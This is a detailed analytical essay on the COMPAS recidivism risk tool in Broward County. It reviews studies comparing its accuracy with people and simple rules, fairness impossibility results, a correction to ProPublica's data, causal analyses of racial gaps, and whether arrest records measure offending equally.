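Dressel and Farid said their results cast significant doubt on "the entire effort of algorithmic recidivism prediction". Several researchers objected, mostly to the comparison with people. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, two of whom had co-written the earlier *Federal Probation* rejoinder to ProPublica, published a rejoinder to this study in the same journal. They argued that COMPAS was more accurate than individual participants and only equalled groups of 20. The average participant was right 62% of the time, but individual accuracy ranged from 38% to 80%. Their objection is reasonable for courts, where a single judge usually decides.

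Bansak objected that Dressel and Farid's study had looked mainly at yes-or-no predictions, whereas courts often want to know how likely a new offence is. He treated the share of the 20 participants who predicted a new offence as the group's estimate of its probability, and compared these estimates with what happened. The group was overconfident, with too many estimates near 0% or 100%. Its average squared error was 0.240, compared with about 0.20 to 0.22 for both of his statistical models. The difference matters to an agency that sorts people into several levels of supervision. However, Dressel and Farid had not claimed that the participants' votes were probabilities.

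Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with changes they thought would make it more like a real court. Across four sets of cases, 645 participants made 32,250 predictions. Two of the sets came from Broward, one for any new arrest and one for violent arrests only. Some participants were told after each answer whether they were right, as in the original study, and others were not. For those who received this feedback, the accuracy figures cover only their last ten answers, to allow them time to learn.

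| | Any new arrest (48% of defendants) | Violent arrest (11% of defendants) |
|---|---|---|
| People with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| People without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 68% | 89% |

The original result held up for predicting any new arrest. For violent arrests, people did much worse than the statistical tools, especially without feedback. They overestimated the risk even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare such arrests were. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, which matches the accuracy of predicting that nobody would be arrested for violence, and the participants did worse than that.

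In Scientific American, Dressel and Farid defended giving participants feedback. Dressel noted that people on Mechanical Turk may have no experience of criminal justice, unlike people who make such predictions at work. Farid agreed that those who use tools like COMPAS have more expertise than his participants did. On this view, feedback makes up for some of the participants' lack of experience. Judges may still have less chance to learn than the participants did, because the results of a decision can take years to appear and judges never hear about some of them.

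This dispute is about whether software predicts better than people. It does not undermine the finding that a two-feature formula had roughly the same accuracy and racial gap in error rates as COMPAS, because that comparison involved no human predictions.

### Whether more information would help

The other two sets of cases in Lin and colleagues' study provide a more direct test of the claim that age and priors are enough. They came from a midwestern and a southwestern state and included results from the Level of Service Inventory–Revised, a risk tool that also covers factors such as employment and substance use. The researchers could therefore compare predictions from five basic facts with predictions from those facts plus ten more.

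The extra facts hardly changed how often the researchers' own statistical model made the right yes-or-no prediction, but they did help it rank people from low to high risk. Lin and colleagues explain that few people in these data had an estimated risk above 50%, so the best yes-or-no prediction was almost always "no", with or without the extra facts. Those facts could move someone's estimated risk from 10% to 30% without changing the prediction.

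In the southwestern state, 9% of people returned to prison or jail. With the fuller descriptions from that state, the half that the statistical model ranked as riskiest included 80% of those who reoffended. The riskiest half included 74% when ranked by the existing risk tool and 58% when ranked by the human participants, only slightly more than the 50% expected from picking people at random. In the midwestern data, the figures were 66% for the model, 62% for the tool and 57% for the participants.

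Accuracy at a single cut-off is therefore limited evidence that two features are sufficient. Dressel and Farid also could not test whether answers to questions about work or drug use would have improved their models, because ProPublica's file does not contain them. COMPAS had some of those answers but was no more accurate in Broward, perhaps because they added little there or because the formula used them poorly.

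### Predicting arrest from age alone

Rudin and colleagues chose a simple rule that predicts a new arrest within two years if the defendant is 24 or younger, and no new arrest otherwise. The rule uses no questionnaire or criminal record, and its only statistical fitting was the choice of 24 as the cut-off. They applied it to the Broward defendants and compared its errors with those of the general COMPAS score. To check that a few unusual cases had not produced the result, they randomly divided the data into ten parts and calculated the error rates in each, and the pattern was consistent across all ten.

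The rule's false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for black defendants than for white defendants, and its false negative rate was about 10 points lower. Both gaps are roughly half as large as COMPAS's at ProPublica's cut-off. Because the black defendants were younger, the rule labelled more of them higher risk, whether or not they were arrested again.

The paper's abstract and main text describe this result differently. The abstract says that a model based entirely on age is "as 'unfair' as COMPAS" by ProPublica's definition. The main text says that COMPAS seems to be more unfair than age, and suggests that other features that differ between the groups, together with age, might explain the rest. The figures support the main text. This particular rule reproduced about half of the gap, whereas the abstract implies that age alone could reproduce all of it.

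The estimate that age accounts for half the gap needs some care, because the age rule labels fewer people higher risk than COMPAS does. The median age at assessment was above 24 in both groups, so the rule must label fewer than half of each, while COMPAS labels well over half of black defendants higher risk. When ProPublica counted only deciles 8 to 10 as high risk, which also labels fewer people, the COMPAS gap in false positive rates fell to about 11 points, close to that of the age rule. An age rule with a higher cut-off, such as 30, might have a larger gap than the one at 24. Rudin and colleagues' result shows that age can produce a substantial gap, but testing a single cut-off can't show the most that age could account for.

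### A rule list short enough to memorise

Angelino and colleagues were interested in secrecy as well as race. Courts that buy a proprietary tool are presumably getting better predictions than an open rule could offer, and the researchers wanted to know whether that was true. They wrote a program called CORELS, short for Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists, which searches for the best short list of if-then rules. For the Broward data, one of the lists it found was:

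1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict a new arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three priors, predict a new arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three priors, predict a new arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no new arrest.

The first rule that fits a defendant decides the prediction, and later rules no longer matter. The following invented defendants show how it works:

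| Defendant | Prediction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Man, 19, no priors | New arrest | Rule 1 |
| Woman, 19, three priors | No new arrest | No earlier rule fits |
| Woman, 22, three priors | New arrest | Rule 2 |
| Man, 30, three priors | No new arrest | No earlier rule fits |
| Man, 50, four priors | New arrest | Rule 3 |

Some of these results are odd. The 19-year-old woman has the same record as the 22-year-old and is younger, which normally means a higher risk, yet the list predicts a new arrest only for the older woman. The 50-year-old man might have had all four priors before he turned 25, but the list does not include their dates. These oddities arise partly because the list is so short. They are also easy to find and debate, which is the main advantage of publishing a rule.

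CORELS searches for the rule list with the lowest score, which is the share of defendants in the training data that the list gets wrong plus a penalty for each rule. There are far too many lists to check one at a time, so the program builds them rule by rule and abandons an unfinished list once it can prove that no way of completing it would beat the best list found so far. When it has examined or ruled out every possibility, it can certify that the remaining list is the best for the training data and the conditions the researchers allowed, such as the particular age bands. That list may not be the best predictor for new defendants.

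On defendants held out from training, the rule lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. The COMPAS figure differs slightly from Dressel and Farid's 65.4% because Angelino and colleagues used a subset of the data. Angelino and colleagues wrote that their models could not be used to make policy because they are not causal and do not account for the consequences of false positives and false negatives.

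The rule list had higher true positive and false positive rates for black defendants. The true positive rate is the share of people with a new arrest for whom the rule list predicted one, so a higher rate means fewer false negatives. COMPAS's errors differed by race in the same direction. Rudin worked on the rule list paper and later, in a paper with colleagues, described the list as "just as unfair as COMPAS" by ProPublica's definition.

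They also described it as a model involving age and the number of priors, which leaves out sex. That description is accurate for anyone over 20, but among 18-to-20-year-olds with three priors or fewer, sex alone decides the prediction. Part of the racial gap could therefore come from differences in the proportion of young men in each group. Dressel and Farid's two-feature model is better evidence of what age and priors can do by themselves, because it does not use sex.

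## Why a rule that ignores race can still make unequal errors

None of the simple rules used race, yet all of them wrongly flagged a larger share of black defendants than of white defendants. A rule that treats identical people the same way can do this if a larger share of one group meets its criteria. The published data only partly show how much of COMPAS's error-rate gap arises this way.

### An example with two kinds of people

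Suppose that every defendant is either high-risk or low-risk. High-risk people reoffend 60% of the time and low-risk people 30% of the time, whichever group they belong to. Group A is 60% high-risk and group B is 40% high-risk. A rule flags all the high-risk people and nobody else, without knowing anyone's group. With 1,000 people in each group, the results are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
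| Flagged, reoffended | 360 | 240 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 240 | 160 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 120 | 180 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 280 | 420 |
| False positive rate | 240 / 520 = 46% | 160 / 580 = 28% |
| False negative rate | 120 / 480 = 25% | 180 / 420 = 43% |

The false positives are high-risk people who did not reoffend. A larger share of group A is high-risk, so high-risk people also make up a larger share of its non-reoffenders. The false negatives are low-risk people who did reoffend, and group B has more of them. Within each risk level, the rule treats the two groups the same.

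In a regression that controlled for reoffending, as ProPublica's did, people in group A would still have 2.25 times the odds of being flagged.

The numbers are invented to give error rates similar to those of COMPAS, so the resemblance is not evidence about COMPAS. They show only that a gap of this size can arise even when race is not an input and people of the same kind reoffend at the same rate regardless of race.

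### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that connects the error rates of any yes-or-no rule to the base rate:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

- FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, so 1 − FNR is the share of reoffenders whom the rule catches.
- p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends.
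- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who reoffend. Predictive parity means that the groups have the same PPV.

The equation follows from counting people. There are p / (1 − p) reoffenders for every non-reoffender, and the rule flags a share 1 − FNR of those reoffenders. For each reoffender it flags, it also flags (1 − PPV) / PPV non-reoffenders. Multiplying the three terms gives the number of wrongly flagged people per non-reoffender, which is the false positive rate.

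ProPublica's counts for Broward County give these values:

| | p / (1 − p) | (1 − PPV) / PPV | 1 − FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1.059 | 0.588 | 0.720 | 44.8% |
| White defendants | 0.649 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 23.5% |

The products match the false positive rates that ProPublica reported, as they must, because the equation is true of any table of this kind. Its separate terms help to describe the gap. The black false positive rate is 1.91 times the white one, and this ratio is the product of three factors. The difference in base rates contributes 1.63, and the larger share of black reoffenders whom COMPAS flagged contributes 1.38. The slightly higher PPV for black defendants narrows the gap, with a factor of 0.85.

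### What unequal base rates rule out

A rule's false positive rate in a group equals p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR), where p is the group's base rate of reoffending, PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR is the false negative rate. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, their false positive and false negative rates therefore cannot both be equal, unless the rule never flags anyone wrongly. If COMPAS had had the same PPV for black and white defendants and had missed the same share of reoffenders in each group, its false positive rate would still have been 1.63 times as high for black defendants.

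A related result covers risk scores that are probabilities. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions:

- Calibration: among people in each group with a score of 30%, for example, 30% reoffend.
- Balance for reoffenders: reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for non-reoffenders: non-reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.

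"Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" proves that a score can meet three conditions at once only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate *p*. If reoffenders average *x* and non-reoffenders average *y*, then *p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, which rearranges to *p* / (1 − *p*) = *y* / (1 − *x*). If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, *p* must be the same too, unless the score is perfect, in which case *x* is 1 and *y* is 0.

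In the two-type example, a score of 60% for high-risk people and 30% for low-risk people is calibrated in both groups. Yet the average score among people who do not reoffend is 44% in group A and 38% in group B. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that even approximately meeting the conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. Their theorem applies to human judgements as well as software.

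Starting from equal error rates leads to the same conflict. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical parole tool with false positive and false negative rates of 40% for both women and men. Half of the women and two-thirds of the men fail on parole. Among people predicted to fail, the prediction is wrong for 40% of the women and 25% of the men. Among those predicted to succeed, it is wrong for 40% of the women and 57% of the men.

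### Why the gap could have been a different size

Chouldechova calls the difference in COMPAS's error rates a "direct consequence" of predictive parity and unequal base rates. She is right that these conditions produce some difference, but her equation allows many combinations of error rates, which she goes on to examine.

One option is to keep the PPV at 59%, the white defendants' figure, in both groups and lower the false positive rate for black defendants to match the rate for white defendants. By her estimate, the tool would then miss about 70% of black reoffenders, instead of 28%. Another option is to give up predictive parity. For black defendants to have the same two error rates as white defendants, the equation requires a PPV of about 70% for them, against 59% for white defendants. A higher cut-off for black defendants could probably bring the error rates close to equal, since Flores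 and colleagues found that the score ranked people about equally well within each group. But the higher-risk label would then depend directly on race.

Better prediction can also shrink the gap. If high-risk people in the invented example reoffended 90% of the time and low-risk people 10%, the false positive rates would be 14% and 7%. The gap would drop from 18 to 7 percentage points, even though the base rates would be further apart than before.

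A smaller gap in false positive rates does not always mean a better tool, however. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) considers predictions of violent rearrest in Broward, where 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for a violent crime. Discarding information that distinguishes high-risk from low-risk black defendants lowers their false positive rate. When that rate has fallen to the white rate, the score ranks a black defendant who was rearrested for a violent crime above one who wasn't just 57% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance.

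Two rules can also have very different racial gaps in error rates when applied to the same people. *Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?* (Chouldechova and G'Sell, 2017) compared COMPAS with a rule based only on the number of priors. The cut-offs flagged similar shares of defendants, 39% for COMPAS and 42% for the priors rule. COMPAS was right 66% of the time and the priors rule 64%, but they classified 32% of defendants differently. Among young men, the racial gap in false positive rates was large for COMPAS and almost zero for the priors rule.

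The base rates were the same for both rules, so they cannot explain why only one had a gap. The result also suggests that young black and white men without a new arrest were about equally likely to have more priors than the cut-off. Much of COMPAS's gap among them must then come from something else, possibly exact age, which affects the score a good deal among the young, or another input, such as age at first arrest or schooling.

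The equation also does not show that a rule's inputs are fair. It holds for any outcome someone chooses to count, including new arrests, which miss many offences. According to FBI figures Chouldechova cites, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes.

A gap in false positive rates can also do harm, even when it is unavoidable. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives the maximum penalty to everyone labelled high risk and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between the groups is then the difference in their false positive rates multiplied by the number of months between the minimum and maximum penalties. With the Broward rates and a maximum 12 months longer than the minimum, black non-reoffenders would serve about two and a half months more on average than white non-reoffenders.

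### The data error that inflated the base rates

The Broward base rates used above are too high. The economist Matias Barenstein found the reason and corrected it in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*.

ProPublica's criminal records ended on April 1, 2016, so only people assessed by April 1, 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica correctly dropped people assessed later who had not reoffended, but kept those who had. As a result, everyone in the file assessed after April 1, 2014 was a reoffender. Barenstein removed these 998 people, which reduced the file from 7,214 to 6,216 people and the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

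His counts by race show which figures change. Each cell gives the rate for black defendants first and white defendants second.

| | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% / 39% | 43% / 30% |
| Higher-risk label followed by a new arrest (PPV) | 63% / 59% | 55% / 49% |
| Low-risk label followed by a new arrest | 35% / 29% | 27% / 22% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% / 23.5% | 44.8% / 23.5% |
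| False negative rate | 28.0% / 47.7% | 27.9% / 48.8% |
| Correct labels | 63.8% / 67.0% | 62.4% / 68.9% |

The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people without a new arrest, and Barenstein removed none of those. The false negative rates hardly change, because COMPAS had labelled 62% of the reoffenders he removed as higher risk, compared with 63% of those who belonged in the file. ProPublica's main finding about unequal errors therefore still holds after the correction.

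The correction matters more for Northpointe's defence of the tool. In the corrected file, slightly more than half of the white defendants labelled higher risk had no new arrest within two years. The higher-risk label was still right more often for black defendants, but the difference in PPV between the groups grows from about 4 percentage points to about 6, so COMPAS is further from predictive parity than the original figures suggested.

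Correcting the base rates does not remove the conflict between fairness measures. The first term of Chouldechova's equation becomes 0.749 for black defendants and 0.433 for white defendants. The ratio between them rises from 1.63 to 1.73, so predictive parity would require slightly more unequal errors than before.

Barenstein also checked the base rate with a survival analysis, which tracks how many people remain without a new arrest over time. Within two years, 34% of the larger group of 10,331 defendants had reoffended, compared with 46% in ProPublica's two-year file and 37% in the corrected one. With an earlier cut-off of January 15, 2014, the base rate was 36.3%, almost the same as his main estimate.

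### Defendants with the same number of priors

Rudin and colleagues objected that ProPublica's comparison of error rates ignored age and criminal history, which its regression was meant to control for. Chouldechova had already partly accounted for these factors. She grouped defendants by number of priors and compared the false positive rates of black and white defendants within each group. She then repeated the comparison using only people charged with misdemeanours, the least serious category.

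False positive rates rose with the number of priors for both black and white defendants, but a gap between the groups remained even among people with few priors or none. Chouldechova calls the differences "considerable" but shows the rates only in a bar chart, without printing the values. If the number of priors is an adequate measure of criminal record, longer records among black defendants cannot explain the whole gap.

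This comparison does not hold age fixed. In another of her regressions, each year of age lowers the log-odds of a false positive by 0.079. If black defendants were five years younger than white defendants with the same number of priors, as they were across the whole file, age would add about 0.4 to the racial gap in log-odds. The raw gap is 0.976, so age could explain a substantial part of the gap that remains within each range of priors.

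Chouldechova (2016) points out in the first version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a tool's false positive rates could be equal across races overall and still differ by race among people with similar records. Anyone who wants equal error rates therefore has to decide which groups to compare.

### Defendants of the same age and record

A rule based only on age and number of priors gives the same label to everyone who matches on both. Within such a group, it flags either everyone or no one, so black and white non-reoffenders have the same false positive rate. If COMPAS's false positive rates differed by race within these groups, something other than current age and number of priors would have to be causing the difference.

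An exact comparison would need enough black and white non-reoffenders at each combination of age and record, and a full record for each person, including arrests outside Broward and the age at first arrest. ProPublica's file has 3,283 black and white defendants without a new arrest. Dividing them among 40 ages and 10 levels of prior record gives an average of about eight people per combination, and many combinations would contain only one race. Researchers therefore have to use broad categories, or a regression that assumes how age and priors affect the label.

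In an appendix, Chouldechova used a regression. She took only the defendants who did not reoffend and estimated the odds that COMPAS had labelled them higher risk. With race as the only variable, black defendants had about 2.6 times the odds of white defendants. After she added age, sex, number of priors and whether the charge was a misdemeanour, the ratio fell to 1.72, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 2.0. Her coefficients imply these false positive rates for men charged with felonies:

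| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22, no priors | 35% | 48% |
| Aged 30, one prior | 27% | 39% |
| Aged 50, no priors | 5% | 9% |

The remaining gap is 12 or 13 percentage points for the two younger men, compared with 21 points in the raw data. Being black was associated with the same increase in the odds of a false positive as being seven years younger or having two more priors.

Chouldechova's model is closely related to ProPublica's regression. Among people who did not reoffend, a false positive is a higher-risk label, so her model compares scores within that group. But she entered age in single years, where ProPublica used three broad bands, and her race coefficient was 0.547, against ProPublica's 0.477. The samples differ, so the coefficients are not directly comparable, but her result is evidence that the age bands alone did not produce ProPublica's finding. The data error does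 not affect her result, because she left out everyone with a new arrest.

Her model still assumes that each year of age and each prior changes the log-odds by a constant amount. The Duke reconstruction gives reason to doubt this for age. Barenstein adds that the file gives people's ages in April 2016, when ProPublica collected the data, rather than when COMPAS assessed them. The regression also omits work, schooling and drug problems.

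*Algorithmic Bias in Recidivism Prediction* (2019) matched similar black and white defendants in ProPublica's violence file and compared their predictions, without separating out the false positives. In the version with the closest matches overall, black defendants had 1.87 times the odds of being predicted to reoffend. The difference was statistically significant with two of the matching methods, but not with two others that limited how different matched people could be. The paper suggests that this limit excluded important cases, but poor matches could also have inflated the difference with the first two methods.

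Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021), in *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, estimated how much race contributed to each defendant's label. Their method starts with the average label for all defendants, then narrows the group one characteristic at a time to people who share the defendant's race, age band, range of priors, sex and type of charge. Race's contribution is the change in the average label when race is added, averaged over every possible order of the characteristics. By this measure, race raised the chance of a higher-risk label by an average of 6.7 percentage points for black defendants and lowered it by 10.1 points for white defendants. But in some orders race is added before age and priors, so the method attributes to race differences that age and priors could explain. The figures therefore do not measure the racial gap among defendants of the same age and record.

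Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023) examined false positives in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*. They predicted how often COMPAS would have flagged black non-reoffenders if it had treated them like other non-reoffenders with the same recorded characteristics. Among the subgroups they searched, the actual labels differed most from this prediction for black men, and the difference was statistically significant. Before any adjustment, the false positive rate was 44% for black men and 19% for other men.

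Simulations by Boxer and colleagues show why even a gap among people with the same recorded characteristics is hard to interpret. The researchers raised one subgroup's true and predicted risk by the same amount, so the predictions stayed accurate, but the search for unequal false positive rates still singled out that subgroup. COMPAS might produce a gap in the same way if its questionnaire picks up differences in risk that the Broward file doesn't record.

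In the earlier invented example, all the men are 30 years old and have two priors, but more of the black men are unemployed. The formula that flags the unemployed men does not use race, yet its false positive rate is 52% for black men and 23% for white men.

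## Whether criminal history is a neutral control

The comparisons so far have treated two defendants as similar if they had the same age and prior record. That works only if records reflect past behaviour equally accurately for both races. If police arrest black people more readily than white people for the same behaviour, race affects the score partly through prior record, and controlling for prior record removes that part of the racial difference.

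If a white man and a black man each commit 20 minor offences over several years, and police arrest the white man for one offence in ten and the black man for one in five, the white man will have two priors and the black man four. In ProPublica's regression, two extra priors multiply the odds of a higher general score by 1.7, slightly more than being black does. But to estimate the effect of race, the regression compares the black man with a white man who also has four priors, and who has probably committed 40 offences. A formula that gave those two men the same score would show no racial gap, although the black man had offended half as often.

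### Direct and indirect effects

In a causal diagram, an arrow points from each cause to its effect. One path to a COMPAS score goes from race to arrests, then to the criminal record, then to the score. Another goes from race to schooling and work, then to the Vocational/Educational subscale. An arrow directly from race to the score would mean that the formula uses race, which the company denies.

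An effect is indirect if it passes through a mediator that the analyst has included, and direct if it does not. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) illustrates the difference with old admissions data from the University of California, Berkeley, where men had a 14% advantage over women. Some of that advantage could have come from staff who preferred men, and some from the departments that men and women applied to. Comparing applicants to the same department is the right way to look for biased staff, but it can't show why women so often applied to departments that rejected most people.

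Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define the two effects formally. Let Y(*a*, M(*b*)) be the score a person would get if his race were *a* but his record were the one he would have had with race *b*. For a change from white to black:

- direct effect = average Y(black, M(white)) − average Y(white, M(white))
- indirect effect = average Y(black, M(black)) − average Y(black, M(white))

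The total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. The direct effect is how much the score would change if a person's race were different but their record stayed the same, as in experiments where researchers send employers identical CVs under different names. The indirect effect is how much the score would change if only the record were different. No experiment could change a person's lifetime of encounters with the police, so estimates of the indirect effect depend on assumptions about which arrows belong in the causal diagram.

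ProPublica and the Duke group both controlled for prior record, so they disagreed only about how much racial difference in COMPAS scores remained. That remainder is at most the direct effect of race plus any effect through inputs they could not see.

Race can also be associated with a score without causing it. Black defendants in Broward are younger on average than white defendants, though their race does not cause this. Plečko and Bareinboim call such differences spurious. They also show that effects along different paths can cancel out. In a hypothetical company, an indirect effect of 14 percentage points and an equal and opposite spurious effect produce no overall gap in hiring.

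### How much of the Broward gap runs through the record

Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, divided up the racial gap in Northpointe's predictions for Broward County. They compared white defendants with everyone else. In their diagram, race can affect juvenile offences, prior offences and the severity of the current charge, and all of these can affect the prediction. Age and sex are associated with race but not caused by it. They then divided up the gap in recorded reoffending in the same way. The table gives the excess for non-white defendants in percentage points, with 95% margins of error. (The paper prints the indirect and spurious effects with minus signs because its formula subtracts them.)

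| | Northpointe's prediction | Recorded reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6.0 ± 3.0 | −0.1 ± 2.6 |
| Through record and charge | 7.7 ± 1.5 | 5.1 ± 1.2 |
| Through age and sex | 3.8 ± 1.6 | 3.2 ± 1.5 |
| Total | 17.5 | 8.2 |

Differences in criminal record and charge account for 44% of the racial gap in predictions, the largest part. After controlling for age and sex, a gap of 13.7 points remains, and controlling for record and charge as well removes more than half of it. If the part explained by record and charge counts as racial bias, ProPublica's method missed most of the bias.

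Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that the direct effect of 6 points violates the doctrine of disparate treatment, which forbids treating people differently because of their race. The estimate does not establish this, because their diagram leaves out work, schooling and drugs. A formula that ignores race could produce the 6 points, as it could the gaps between similar defendants estimated earlier.

The two columns are also hard to compare because a yes-or-no prediction can magnify a small difference in risk. *Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) describes a company whose past hiring gave women a 49% chance of a job and men a 51% chance. If a program predicts "hired" for anyone with a chance of at least 50%, it selects every man and no woman. In the earlier example with two kinds of people, the rule turned a 6-point gap in reoffending (48% for group A and 42% for group B) into a 20-point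 gap in who was flagged (60% and 40%). A larger racial gap in predictions than in arrests, along any path, is therefore weak evidence that COMPAS adds bias of its own. *Mind the Gap* found that the cut-off made a pronounced contribution to all three effects in the COMPAS data.

Nabi and Shpitser restricted their analysis to black and white defendants and treated prior convictions as the only mediator. They estimated that the direct effect of being black multiplied the odds of recidivism by 1.3. They could not run COMPAS, so they trained a substitute model to predict its scores from priors, age and sex, but not race. They estimated the direct effect of race in a larger model constrained to match the substitute, and got an odds ratio of 2.1. Their best guess was that Northpointe's model is "severely discriminatory".

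That conclusion is too strong because priors, age and sex are only some of the inputs. The study also doesn't establish whether the path through the criminal record is fair. Nabi and Shpitser assumed it was fair "for illustration" and wrote that which paths are discriminatory depends on the field.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) make a bolder causal claim in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*. They report that black defendants' scores were 12% to 19% higher than those of otherwise similar people, and that race "actually causes" higher scores. They used three methods. The first gives extra weight to underrepresented people, such as young defendants who are not black, until the groups resemble each other. The second discards people who have no close match. The third, a causal forest, uses many decision trees to compare similar people.

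All three methods control for measured variables. They can avoid some of the problems of a regression that assumes the wrong relationship between age and score, but they cannot balance the groups on unrecorded facts. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say they controlled for socioeconomic status, though ProPublica's file has no measure of work, schooling or income. They also found that Hispanic defendants scored higher than comparable people, whereas ProPublica's regression found that Hispanic defendants had lower odds of a higher general score than white defendants. The comparison groups differ, but the disagreement suggests that the choice of method matters a good deal.

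They criticise arrest data as racially distorted, yet their estimate of 12% to 19% holds criminal history fixed. If they are right about arrests, that estimate leaves out part of the effect of race. They also report that models such as COMPAS amplify the bias in their training data, by which they mean the Broward file. But the COMPAS formula already existed when it was used to score those defendants in 2013 and 2014, so the formula cannot have been fitted to that file. The amplification finding is about other models fitted to the same data.

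### The same data with a different diagram

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, reached almost the opposite result, although Bareinboim also worked on the diagram described above. They used a program that tests for statistical independence between variables and rules out arrows that do not fit, rather than starting from a fixed diagram. They then applied some background knowledge, such as that a person's record cannot change his age. The resulting diagram had no causal path from race to the score, either directly or through priors and charges.

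| | Plečko and Bareinboim | Rho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Groups compared | Non-white and white | Black and everyone else |
| Can race affect the record? | Yes | No |
| Direct effect | 6 points | 0 |
| Effect through record and charge | 7.7 points | 0 |
| Spurious | 3.8 points | 23 to 28 points |

The zeros follow from the diagram. Once it has no path from race to the score, the entire gap must be spurious, meaning it comes from unmeasured causes related to both race and the score. Rho and colleagues suggest the defendant's zip code as one such cause. COMPAS was fair with respect to race by one definition they tested, but they argue that the spurious gap should count as unfair when the variables behind it are unknown.

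Their description of the gap is misleading in one respect. They write that a defendant's chance of a high score would have been 23 to 28 points higher had he been black, but in their diagram, changing his race would change nothing. The 23 to 28 points are a difference between actual groups of defendants.

Race probably has some effect on arrests, and the analysis was poorly suited to finding one. It reduced each variable to two categories, so it treated a defendant with three priors the same as one with thirty. Users of a program of this kind must also help it choose when several diagrams fit the data equally well. But the alternative diagram is also questionable, because it assumes that no hidden cause affects both the record and the score. Neighbourhood could easily be such a cause, if the police make more arrests in poor areas and people there have more trouble finding work. The 7.7 points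 would then include some of the effect of unemployment.

The legal conclusions also depend on whether a court accepts prior record as a business necessity. Under the doctrine of disparate impact in United States employment law, a neutral rule that harms one group may be unlawful unless the employer can show such a necessity. In the 2023 paper, Plečko and Bareinboim imagined a court that did not accept prior record as a necessity, and Northpointe's predictions failed because of both the direct and indirect effects. In *Mind the Gap*, they imagined a court that did accept it, and only the direct effect violated its requirements. They acknowledged in the 2023 paper that the choice was arbitrary.

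The two papers also describe the indirect effect differently. *Mind the Gap* reports that it was lower for Northpointe's score than for recorded reoffending and finds no cause for concern. The 2023 estimates suggest it was larger for the score, at 7.7 points compared with 5.1. The later analysis may have used a different version of the score, or the minus signs may have caused confusion, since −7.73 is lower than −5.06 but is the larger effect.

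### Criminal history in a federal risk tool

In *Risk, Race, and Recidivism*, Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016) asked the same question about the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, using data on 34,794 federal offenders whom probation officers had assessed with it. The tool performed well on a test similar to the forward test of COMPAS, which Lowenkamp also co-authored. A given score meant about the same chance of a new arrest for black and white offenders.

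In the federal sample, Black offenders scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on average, and criminal history accounted for 66% of that difference. Jabri estimates that in Broward County, Florida, criminal record and current charge accounted for less than a third of the gap among men. The federal figures cannot be applied to COMPAS because they come from a different tool and population. But the federal sample is much larger, and its results make it less likely that the importance of criminal history is peculiar to Broward.

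Skeem and Lowenkamp concluded that criminal history is a mediator between race and future arrest, not a proxy for race. They rejected the word "proxy" because a longer record predicts arrest among black offenders and among white offenders separately, so it carries information that race does not. This is a good answer to the claim that the record is only a stand-in for race. It does not answer the objection about policing, because a count of arrests could predict well within each race and still overstate how much one race offends relative to the other.

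### Whether arrests measure offending equally

An indirect effect of 7.7 points does not show how race affected the record. Police may have arrested black people more often for the same conduct. Black people may also have offended more often, perhaps because of poverty or segregated schools, and in a causal diagram the resulting difference in arrests would still be an effect of race. Only the first explanation would make arrests a worse measure of conduct for one race than for the other.

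Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, argue that researchers should stop treating risk assessment files such as ProPublica's as accurate records of behaviour. Arrests depend on where police patrol and what they choose to enforce. Some tools count charges recorded at booking, which reflect an officer's unreviewed judgement. Someone must also decide whether to count old convictions for conduct that is no longer a crime. The paper quotes the law professor Sandra Mayson, who recalled that when she was a public defender in New Orleans, three past arrests suggested to her that a white man was very bad news, but that a black man had merely been living in the city.

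The evidence of unequal arrests is strong for minor drug offences. In *The War on Marijuana in Black and White* (2013), the American Civil Liberties Union found that black people were 3.7 times as likely as white people to be arrested for marijuana possession in 2010, although surveys showed similar rates of use. Possession has no victim to report it, so arrests depend heavily on whom the police search. Racial differences in how often people carry the drug in public, which surveys of use do not record, could explain some of the gap, but they would have to be very large to explain all of it.

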